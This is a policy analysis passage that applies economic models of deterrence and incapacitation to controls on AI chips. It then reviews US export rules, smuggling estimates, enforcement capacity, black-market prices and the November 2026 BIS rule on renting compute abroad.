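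Finally, the authority must consider its own costs. Fencing a reservoir costs less than surrounding it with police officers, but putting an officer in every car would be an absurdly expensive way to prevent bad driving. Withholding chips resembles the fence as long as the authority only has to control a few manufacturers. It becomes more like putting an officer in every car if the authority must also check every resale and every data center customer. Suing after the harm is usually cheapest, because most dangerous acts harm nobody and never reach a court.

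These criteria favor acting early against shell companies and state programs, which cannot or will not pay penalties, and relying more on penalties for the training run itself against solvent firms. Liability can supplement both approaches. Shavell observes that fire regulation forces a restaurant with few assets to install sprinklers, while the threat of a lawsuit gives a richer one a reason to remove oily rags that no inspector would notice. Protecting model weights also involves many details that inspectors would miss.

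### Shavell's model of deterrence and incapacitation

Acting early is a form of incapacitation, and economists since Becker have written far more about deterrence. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell 2014) combines the two. In the model, people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. A crime brings the offender a gain b and does a larger harm h. The state catches an offender with probability p and can put him in prison, where each period causes him suffering d and costs the state k. It can imprison a young offender for one or two periods, but an old one for only one.

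In Shavell's main example, an offender gains 10 from a crime (b) and loses 20 from each period in prison (d). An old person who faces one period in prison has an expected loss of 20p, where p is the probability of being caught, so he obeys the law only if p is at least 0.5. A young person who faces two periods would lose 40 if caught, plus the chance to commit a crime when he is old, which is worth another 10 if the state does not punish the old. His expected loss is therefore 50p, and he obeys if p is at least 0.2. When p is between 0.2 and 0.5, the state does best to threaten only the young, since punishing the old would cost money without deterring them.

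Below 0.2 the state cannot deter anyone, but it may still gain by imprisoning the young offenders it catches. With k at 5, two periods in prison cost 2 × (20 + 5) = 50. If h is 100, prison prevents a second-period crime with a net harm of 100 − 10 = 90, so the state gains 40 each time it catches a young offender. If h were 40, prison would prevent a net harm of 30 at a cost of 50, and the state should imprison nobody.

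| Detection probability | Who offends | Crimes per person over a lifetime | Social cost before enforcement spending, if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Everyone not in prison | 2 − p | 180 − 40p |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | The old | 1 | 90 |
| 0.5 and above | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Incapacitation reduces crime at any probability p of catching an offender, but only slightly when p is small. Crimes per person fall from 2 to 1.9 when p is 0.1, and to 1.81 when p is 0.19. Deterrence requires a minimum p. When p reaches 0.2, crimes per person fall to 1 because the young stop offending.

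Incapacitation can still be better than deterrence. In one of Shavell's examples, the state must spend 1 to catch offenders with probability 0.1, 88 for 0.2 and 179 for 0.5. Adding the costs of crime and prison brings the totals to 177, 178 and 179, against 180 if the state does nothing. The state does best by catching one offender in ten and imprisoning him, even though it could deter everybody. Earlier writers had mostly recommended incapacitation for people whom no threat would stop. Shavell's result extends the case for it to people who would respond to a threat, when making that threat credible is too expensive. The margin is small, and if reaching 0.2 cost 80 instead of 88, deterring the young would be best.

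The result also reverses when the harm is large, since Shavell shows that deterring everyone always becomes the best policy once h is high enough. If h in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, catching one offender in ten would leave a total cost of almost 19,000, while deterring everyone would cost 179 in total. In the model the state can imprison people only after their first crime, so a low p lets nearly all the harm happen. For dangerous training, this would mean waiting for a developer's first catastrophe before acting to prevent a second, which nobody would choose to do.

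Miceli (2009), in *Deterred or Detained?*, reaches a related conclusion with a model in which offenders live forever and return to crime whenever they leave prison. If the state can set a fine as high as it likes, the fine deters every crime that does more harm than good, so prison has no added benefit. Incapacitation is useful only when deterrence falls short. For AI, this suggests denying chips to a solvent developer only if the authority cannot detect violations often enough, or fine them heavily enough, to deter that developer.

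### How withholding chips differs from imprisonment

Shavell's offenders lose their freedom because the state caught them, whereas chip controls apply to buyers who may have done nothing wrong. For example, a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 restricts access to large amounts of computing power abroad for companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The exporter must look into who owns the data center's customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule doesn't require anyone to show that any of these customers plans a dangerous training run.

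Denying an actor chips has a big advantage over prison, since it can stop the first dangerous run as well as later ones. It also works on an actor that no penalty would deter, or that has never heard of the rule. The hypothetical state program that would comply only if the authority caught it five times in six still cannot train a model without chips. Denial may also stay workable longer than detection as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, finds that as a dangerous run needs fewer chips and smaller buildings, preventing actors from acquiring chips outside the control system remains manageable, while finding hidden data centers eventually becomes impossible.

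The disadvantage of denial is that it burdens lawful users. In Shavell's model, the state pays to imprison only the people it catches, so whether incapacitation is worthwhile does not depend on p, the probability of catching them. Denial costs nearly the same whether or not it stops anyone. Suppose a government refuses chips to 1,000 foreign buyers, each of which loses $10 million of lawful business, and ten of them would otherwise have carried out a dangerous run. If the rule stops all ten, it is worthwhile as long as each run would have done at least $1 billion of harm on average. If nine of the ten obtain chips anyway, the rule is worthwhile only if the one run it stops would have done at least $10 billion of harm. Unlike imprisonment, denial therefore needs a minimum success rate, which depends on how many innocent buyers it affects and how much harm the guilty ones would do. If each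 run would do $1 trillion of harm on average, the rule would break even by stopping one run in a thousand, although some other tool might prevent more harm for the same money.

The same warning follows from Miceli's model, in which imprisoning people reduces welfare if it prevents acts whose benefits exceed their harm. Most uses of AI chips have benefits that exceed their harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it senseless to deny compute to the domestic economy, and warns that building controls into chips at home could push AI into an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers. The argument is weaker against export controls meant to slow a rival. An American official who regards faster Chinese AI development as harmful in itself will not count a Chinese company's lost business as much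 of a cost, although Nvidia's lost sales are still a cost.

Denial is also easier to evade than prison. In the Super Micro case, an executive and a sales manager allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The FBI says the group forged documents and set out fake equipment for auditors to count. If the charges are true, an auditor who only looked at the racks would have found nothing wrong.

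Some buyers may be able to get chips without breaking the rules. BIS's lists of restricted companies historically did not cover separate subsidiaries that BIS had not named, so a listed company could trade through one. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change, and the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027. The rule will not cover companies registered in the United States even when it takes effect, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, though those companies remain responsible for what they export. CBS News found in November 2026 that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

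Denying a buyer new chips also does not affect the chips it already has. Unlike a prisoner, who cannot use what he left outside, a company that stocked up before a ban can keep training. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted servers, which makes them harder to use but does not switch them off.

Evading a denial of chips usually takes several people and several illegal steps, and each step gives the authority another chance to notice. If a scheme needs five steps and the authority has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each one, its chance of noticing at least one is 41 percent. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a group that can fool one auditor can probably fool the next. But a developer that can buy chips freely takes none of these steps. Denial therefore strengthens deterrence, provided that the authority also investigates and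 punishes the people who help buyers get around it.

Cutting off a customer's cloud account is closer to imprisonment. Ansari describes providers suspending accounts or limiting the chips available to customers that have broken the rules, and considers this possible with current technology. As in Shavell's model, the burden falls mainly on violators, but somebody must first detect the violation. Unlike a prisoner, a suspended customer can try another provider.

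### Who takes the place of a removed offender

All of this assumes that removing an offender removes his crimes. Ehrlich argued in *On the Usefulness of Controlling Individuals* (1981) that it often does not. If the police close down one drug dealer, his customers still want drugs, so the price rises, which attracts a new dealer or encourages an existing one to sell more. Ehrlich compares this with closing a gas station for breaking a safety code, which hardly reduces how much gasoline the town's drivers buy.

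The share of the original reduction that lasts depends on two elasticities. Let α be the percentage by which offenses increase when the net reward for an offense rises by 1 percent. Let β be the percentage increase in offenses needed to push that reward down by 1 percent. The share that lasts is β/(α + β). If α is zero, nobody responds to the higher reward and the whole reduction lasts. If α is very large, or β is close to zero, new offenders replace almost everyone the state removes.

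Smuggling chips is much like selling drugs. A broker needs little more than a registered company, some paperwork and a contact abroad, so the elasticity of supply, α, is probably high. Buyers in China have few good substitutes for Nvidia's best chips and will pay more when supplies run short, so the elasticity of demand, β, is probably low. If α were 4 and β were 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, arresting 10 percent of smugglers would cut smuggling by about 1.1 percent.

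*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in each case. A front company buys the servers, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that Janford Realtor, the front company in the Florida case, allegedly paid one supplier $2 million. Such companies are easy to set up, which suggests that they are also easy to replace after arrests, but the cases do not show this happening. The Florida scheme began in 2023 and the alleged Super Micro scheme ran in 2024 and 2025, so the two probably overlapped, and the second did not grow out of arrests in the first. A better test would compare black-market prices and volumes before and after a wave of arrests.

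In Ehrlich's formula for deterrence, by contrast, the effect grows with α. If the authority reduces the net reward for smuggling by 1 percent, smuggling falls by αβ/(α + β) percent. With the same invented numbers, a 10 percent cut in the reward would reduce smuggling by about 4.4 percent, four times as much as arresting a tenth of the smugglers. Seizing shipments and taking back profits affects both current smugglers and people who might join them. Ehrlich estimated from American data for 1960 that deterrence accounted for more than 90 percent of the effect of imprisonment on most serious crimes. However, he compared states in a single year, which is a weak way to separate cause from coincidence, and he had to guess the two elasticities.

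The organizations that train models are harder to replace than the brokers. Few organizations have the money, engineers and data for a very large run, so α should be low, and a laboratory without chips will probably not be replaced within a few months. Ehrlich concluded that incapacitation suits offenders who respond little to incentives and are likely to offend again, a description that fits a determined state program well. He also thought that such offenders deserve punishment "of a different kind", though not necessarily a lighter one.

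A state program may instead buy chips from Huawei or put more effort into algorithms that need less compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether blocking access to compute speeds up algorithmic progress as an open research question. Small-scale substitutes for large clusters already exist. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across several continents, using ordinary internet connections, though those models are much smaller than the leading ones.

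If the aim is to stop dangerous training by anyone, it also matters whether another developer would replace the one that is stopped. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in Shenzhen goes to a buyer somewhere else, perhaps a laboratory in California planning an equally risky run. A developer that gives up such a run also leaves more of the market to its competitors, which increases their reward for going ahead. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so almost any kind of restraint requires rivals to accept it too and to have some way of checking on each other.

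## Export controls on AI chips

US chip controls have the longest record of any tool for limiting AI training, and most of the evidence on how well denying access to chips works comes from them. BIS has rewritten the rules several times since 2022, and the latest version took effect on November 19, 2026.

### From sale to use

If a company in Shanghai orders H200 chips from Nvidia, whether Nvidia needs a license depends first on the chip's performance. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for any data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for some slower chips. The H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has faster memory, has a TPP of about 16,000.

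The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a second set of limits in January, which determines how BIS treats a license application. If a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS decides each application for China on its merits. Otherwise, BIS presumes it will refuse. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer, do not.

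Nvidia must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans. It cannot send China more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen everyone who will use the chips, including people who log in remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. BIS still presumes it will refuse an application when the chips would reach China from a third country, so a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to Shanghai.

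Until November 2026, sellers needed a license to sell AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in or owned from China, wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can now designate more countries, and the same rule restricts sales to data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies.

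Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need a license in the five new countries, though the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without waiting for a BIS license. The exemption may also attract smugglers, since some front companies in past cases were American.

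The seller must also identify the buyer, check the Entity List, and not ignore signs that the chips will go elsewhere. Companies on the list can still receive chips under license. According to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies, mostly for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. BIS granted 16 new licenses for such companies in the last three quarters of 2025. It handled about 30,500 applications that year for goods of every kind and took 62 days on average.

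BIS may inspect chips after they arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. Analysts pick risky shipments from shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check that the goods are there and are being used as promised. An analyst rates the result as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. An unverified rating means that the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared. BIS should put the buyer on a watch list after an unfavorable or unverified rating, and should also start an investigation after an unfavorable one.

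In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for these checks, or about one in 10,000. This ratio understates coverage of chips, since most of those exports were ordinary goods and one visit can cover thousands of chips. BIS's follow-up on the checks it selected is more worrying. Of the 642 checks it selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Analysts had not closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case-tracking software cannot send reminders.

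### Licensed sales to China

The rules have always allowed China to buy some American AI chips. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China versions modified to stay within the limits. BIS extended the controls to those versions in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a license for them in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

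In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Between then and May 2026, American companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four have ties to the Chinese military.

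Few of these chips seem to have reached China. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been very few shipments. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

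The approvals still show how much compute the current rule can release. The chips that BIS approved in six months would supply at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than the best estimate of all the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that the January rule could allow up to one million chips.

### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

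Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from BIS. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. It would have required the government to notify Congress before allowing sales of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries, and given lawmakers 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got a version of the act into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

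The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed had agreed to keep it in the final defense package. The act would now block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for those chips, so the act would mainly prevent the administration from reversing that policy.

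The package also contains the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply US restrictions directly to foreign toolmakers. The current text would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier draft would have barred them from doing. A third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips.

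None of the three was law on December 4. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

### How many chips get through

Customs offices do not count smuggled chips, so researchers estimate their number from criminal cases, market reports and gaps in trade statistics. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400, which suggested a total near 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy. Its overall estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

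Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The diversion estimate starts with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resale estimate starts inside China, where selling banned chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds some for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, the resale method gives 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

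An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made a separate projection for 2025 from the CNAS figure. In H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, the three compare as follows:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

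The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI took its figures for sales per dealer largely from CNAS. Two cases also account for almost 90 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case and about 111,000 in the Megaspeed case. No other case involves more than about 10,000 chips.

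Both of the big cases still rest on allegations. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, though the indictment explicitly alleges only $510 million worth. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China or in places that Nvidia did not count, so Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed by mid-November 2026, and the criminal investigation was still open at the start of December, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singapore is separately investigating whether anyone made false declarations about the company's servers.

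The estimate is also very sensitive to the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share at 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI also counts a scheme as detected when a newspaper or prosecutor uncovers it, by which time the chips may have been running in China for a year. An authority trying to stop a training run would need to find the chips much sooner.

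Trade statistics provide an independent check on the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Ordinary errors could explain some of the gap. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips, which fits the estimates if Malaysia was one of several routes.

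If the estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly right, smugglers delivered enough compute for about 26 clusters of 25,000 H100s, each big enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Dealers sold much of it in small lots to many buyers. But an agreement that depended on keeping prohibited buyers from getting any such cluster would already have failed if even a few of them had pooled their chips.

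### The people who do the checking

Kessler (2026) told Congress that BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, including 25 officials stationed abroad, and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger". The administration asked for $301 million for the unit in 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Mondaq reports that the administration asked for $450 million for the whole of BIS, including its licensing staff, up from $235 million. The enforcement unit's 2026 budget is about 5 percent of the value of the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

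BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in the 2025 fiscal year, across 73 countries and for goods ranging from aircraft parts to chemicals. Only 54 took place before the goods left, roughly one for every 560 license applications. Officers abroad did 88 percent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in mid-2025, or about 135 checks each. At that rate, 65 officers could do almost 8,800.

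There are many AI chips, but they end up in a limited number of large buildings. About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s in May, and BIS could have visited them all in a few weeks. The harder cases are front companies that exist for a few months and buyers that show officers the wrong servers.

Extra staff would help only if BIS lets them work on the right cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes unnamed former and current officials who allege that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips stalled in 2025 after interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. They also allege that investigators began passing leads to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick calls the allegations "completely false". On November 20, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.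 RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, adds that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents and assigned some to guard Lutnick.

Delay also limits what an investigation achieves. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until November 23, 2026. For those 17 months, only Nvidia's decision stopped Megaspeed from buying more Nvidia chips directly.

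### What a leaky ban does to prices

A ban that some sellers evade works somewhat like a tax. Smugglers pay for front companies, middlemen and bribes, and they risk prison, so they charge more and buyers take fewer chips. In one case listed by Epoch AI, 4,800 H100s that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. In another, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million, more than double. In general, according to Epoch AI, chips resell in China for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

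A Chinese developer with $300 million could buy 10,000 chips at a lawful price of $30,000 each. At 1.5 to 2 times that price, it could buy only 5,000 to 6,700 smuggled chips. The ban therefore cuts the compute this developer can buy by a third to a half, even though smugglers sell to anyone who asks.

Smugglers also profit from the markup. A smuggler who doubles the price keeps half of each sale before expenses, so the largest civil fine deters him only if he expects to pay it at least a quarter of the time. At a 50 percent markup, expecting to pay it one time in six would be enough to deter him. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25 percent would be just about high enough to deter a smuggler who doubles the price if every discovery led to a full fine, but few discoveries do.

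Tighter enforcement raises the black-market price of chips further. If the price rises by 20 percent and demand is fairly insensitive to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take about 9 percent fewer chips but spend about 10 percent more in total. Smugglers handle less compute and take in more money, though some of it only covers their extra risk. The black market can therefore grow in dollar terms even as the ban works better.

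The number of smuggled chips is also a poor measure of failure because it can rise when a ban covers more chips. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, buyers who had been supplied legally turned to smugglers. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the next three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. A better measure is how much the controls reduce China's total compute, and the price that Chinese buyers pay gives a rough idea of that reduction.

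### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 9 percent of the world's total, and that a third of them were smuggled. These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. This is a serious omission because Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main data-center hub.

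American companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China in six months, which would have more than doubled China's stock. This is a rough indication of how many more chips China would have bought without US controls. It probably exaggerates demand, because a company that expects BIS to cut its order has a reason to ask for extra. China's government also discourages purchases of American chips, so lifting the controls would not have brought in every chip that companies wanted. Even if China would have bought far fewer than 3.4 million, the controls have probably deprived it of a lot of compute.

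The effect of the controls on China's AI models is harder to establish. Critics point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, a month later. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, far below what American laboratories were thought to spend.

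But DeepSeek's chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2022 rule. They did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links between chips, and Nvidia could sell them lawfully until October 2023. DeepSeek's success showed that the first version of the rule had restricted the wrong thing, but it is weaker evidence about the rules that followed. The $5.6 million figure also left out earlier experiments and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

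DeepSeek's work supports one of the critics' arguments, that scarce chips give developers a reason to find more efficient ways to train. Its engineers spent much of their effort on getting around the H800's slow links. They published their methods, which anybody can now use, and better algorithms weaken every control that counts chips.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Feith (2026), a former US official who supports the controls, told the Senate in June that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still slower than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this uses more electricity, so the number of chips Huawei can make matters more than the speed of each one. Feith cites an Institute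 for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is an Nvidia Blackwell chip) in 2026, while the United States produces 6.89 million.

That shortage comes mostly from the restrictions on chipmaking machines. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. If Huawei could make as many chips as it wanted, the ban on Nvidia's best products would matter much less, so the MATCH Act may be as important as the AI OVERWATCH Act.

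The compute behind leading models doubles about every six months, so a developer with slightly less than half the leader's compute would be expected to trail by six to seven months, which is the lag ChinaTalk estimates for China. China's share of the world's chips is much smaller than that. Its laboratories may be getting more out of each chip, concentrating their chips on fewer projects, renting abroad, or learning from American models that are already public. All of these probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does. The controls have very likely reduced Chinese compute. They may also have added some months to the lag, but this is much less certain because no one can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted.

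### The dispute over selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans help Chinese chipmakers improve by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from American companies. He says selling to China would make its developers depend on American technology. He has also complained that a $50 billion market is "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway and restricted H20 imports even after Washington allowed them. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers would not help it make more chips until it has better chipmaking machines. This reply is convincing for now, but it depends on the restrictions on those machines. If the restrictions fail, Huawei will have a large home market with little foreign competition and many developers who have already adapted their software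 to its chips.

As long as Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, the ban costs it little. The January rule also takes limited supply into account, forbidding sales to China that would delay American orders. If supply catches up with demand, the ban will reduce Nvidia's revenue and leave it with less to spend on research.

*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, opposes the licensed sales. It argues that even a small number of H200s would help China's AI companies and its military, because the H200 is so much better than anything China makes. Kessler played down the risk by pointing to the small number shipped. Both can be right, because a shipment too small to shift the balance between the United States and China can still supply one very large training run.

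Some former officials also object to granting licenses in return for trade concessions or a share of the revenue, since this treats a security rule as something for sale. That objection is strong if the controls are meant to keep a permanent lead. It is weaker if the United States means to offer chips in return for China's compliance with limits on training, but that offer can't include the H200s it has already released for a 25 percent fee.

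## Limits on renting computing power

A cloud provider in Malaysia can buy AI chips and sell time on them to a company in Shenzhen that could not buy them itself. The company's engineers use the chips over the internet, so the chips never enter China and controls on shipments do not stop the arrangement.

BIS accepted such rentals for years, having advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so needs no license, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send AI chips to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether renting counted, according to an article in National Law Review (2026). President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted rentals, but the Trump administration announced that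 May that it would not enforce it. At the same time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies on rented chips could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, but it did not prohibit ordinary commercial training.

### The trade in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained some of their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia, as Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

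The largest known rental deal is ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes the arrangement as legal at the time, and Nvidia had no objection. The operator, Aolani Cloud, had only about $100 million worth of hardware before the deal. Measured by TPP, the new cluster would equal about 82,000 H100s, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. At 35 percent of its top speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

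Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one of them, Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. These are individual deals, so the total trade is at least this large.

Renting also makes smuggling harder to define. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for diversion, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An inspector who found every Megaspeed chip in its proper rack would rule out diversion, but Chinese engineers could still be using all of them.

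### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS now restricts these rentals by controlling chip sales. Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Being aware of a high probability that this is the case counts as knowing. The list covers Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

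A provider crosses the limit with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or a fourth 72-chip rack of GB300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a license. BIS adds up the compute in data centers that operate as a unified whole by sharing work or copying data between them. Otherwise a provider could avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster among several small buildings. Lawyers differ slightly on whose use counts. WilmerHale's description suggests adding together all the restricted customers at a site, whereas Katten advises providers to track each customer group separately.

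The obligation continues after the sale. If a data center in Thailand first serves German customers and later rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a license. This also applies to American operators abroad. But the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because chips inside the United States have never been exported.

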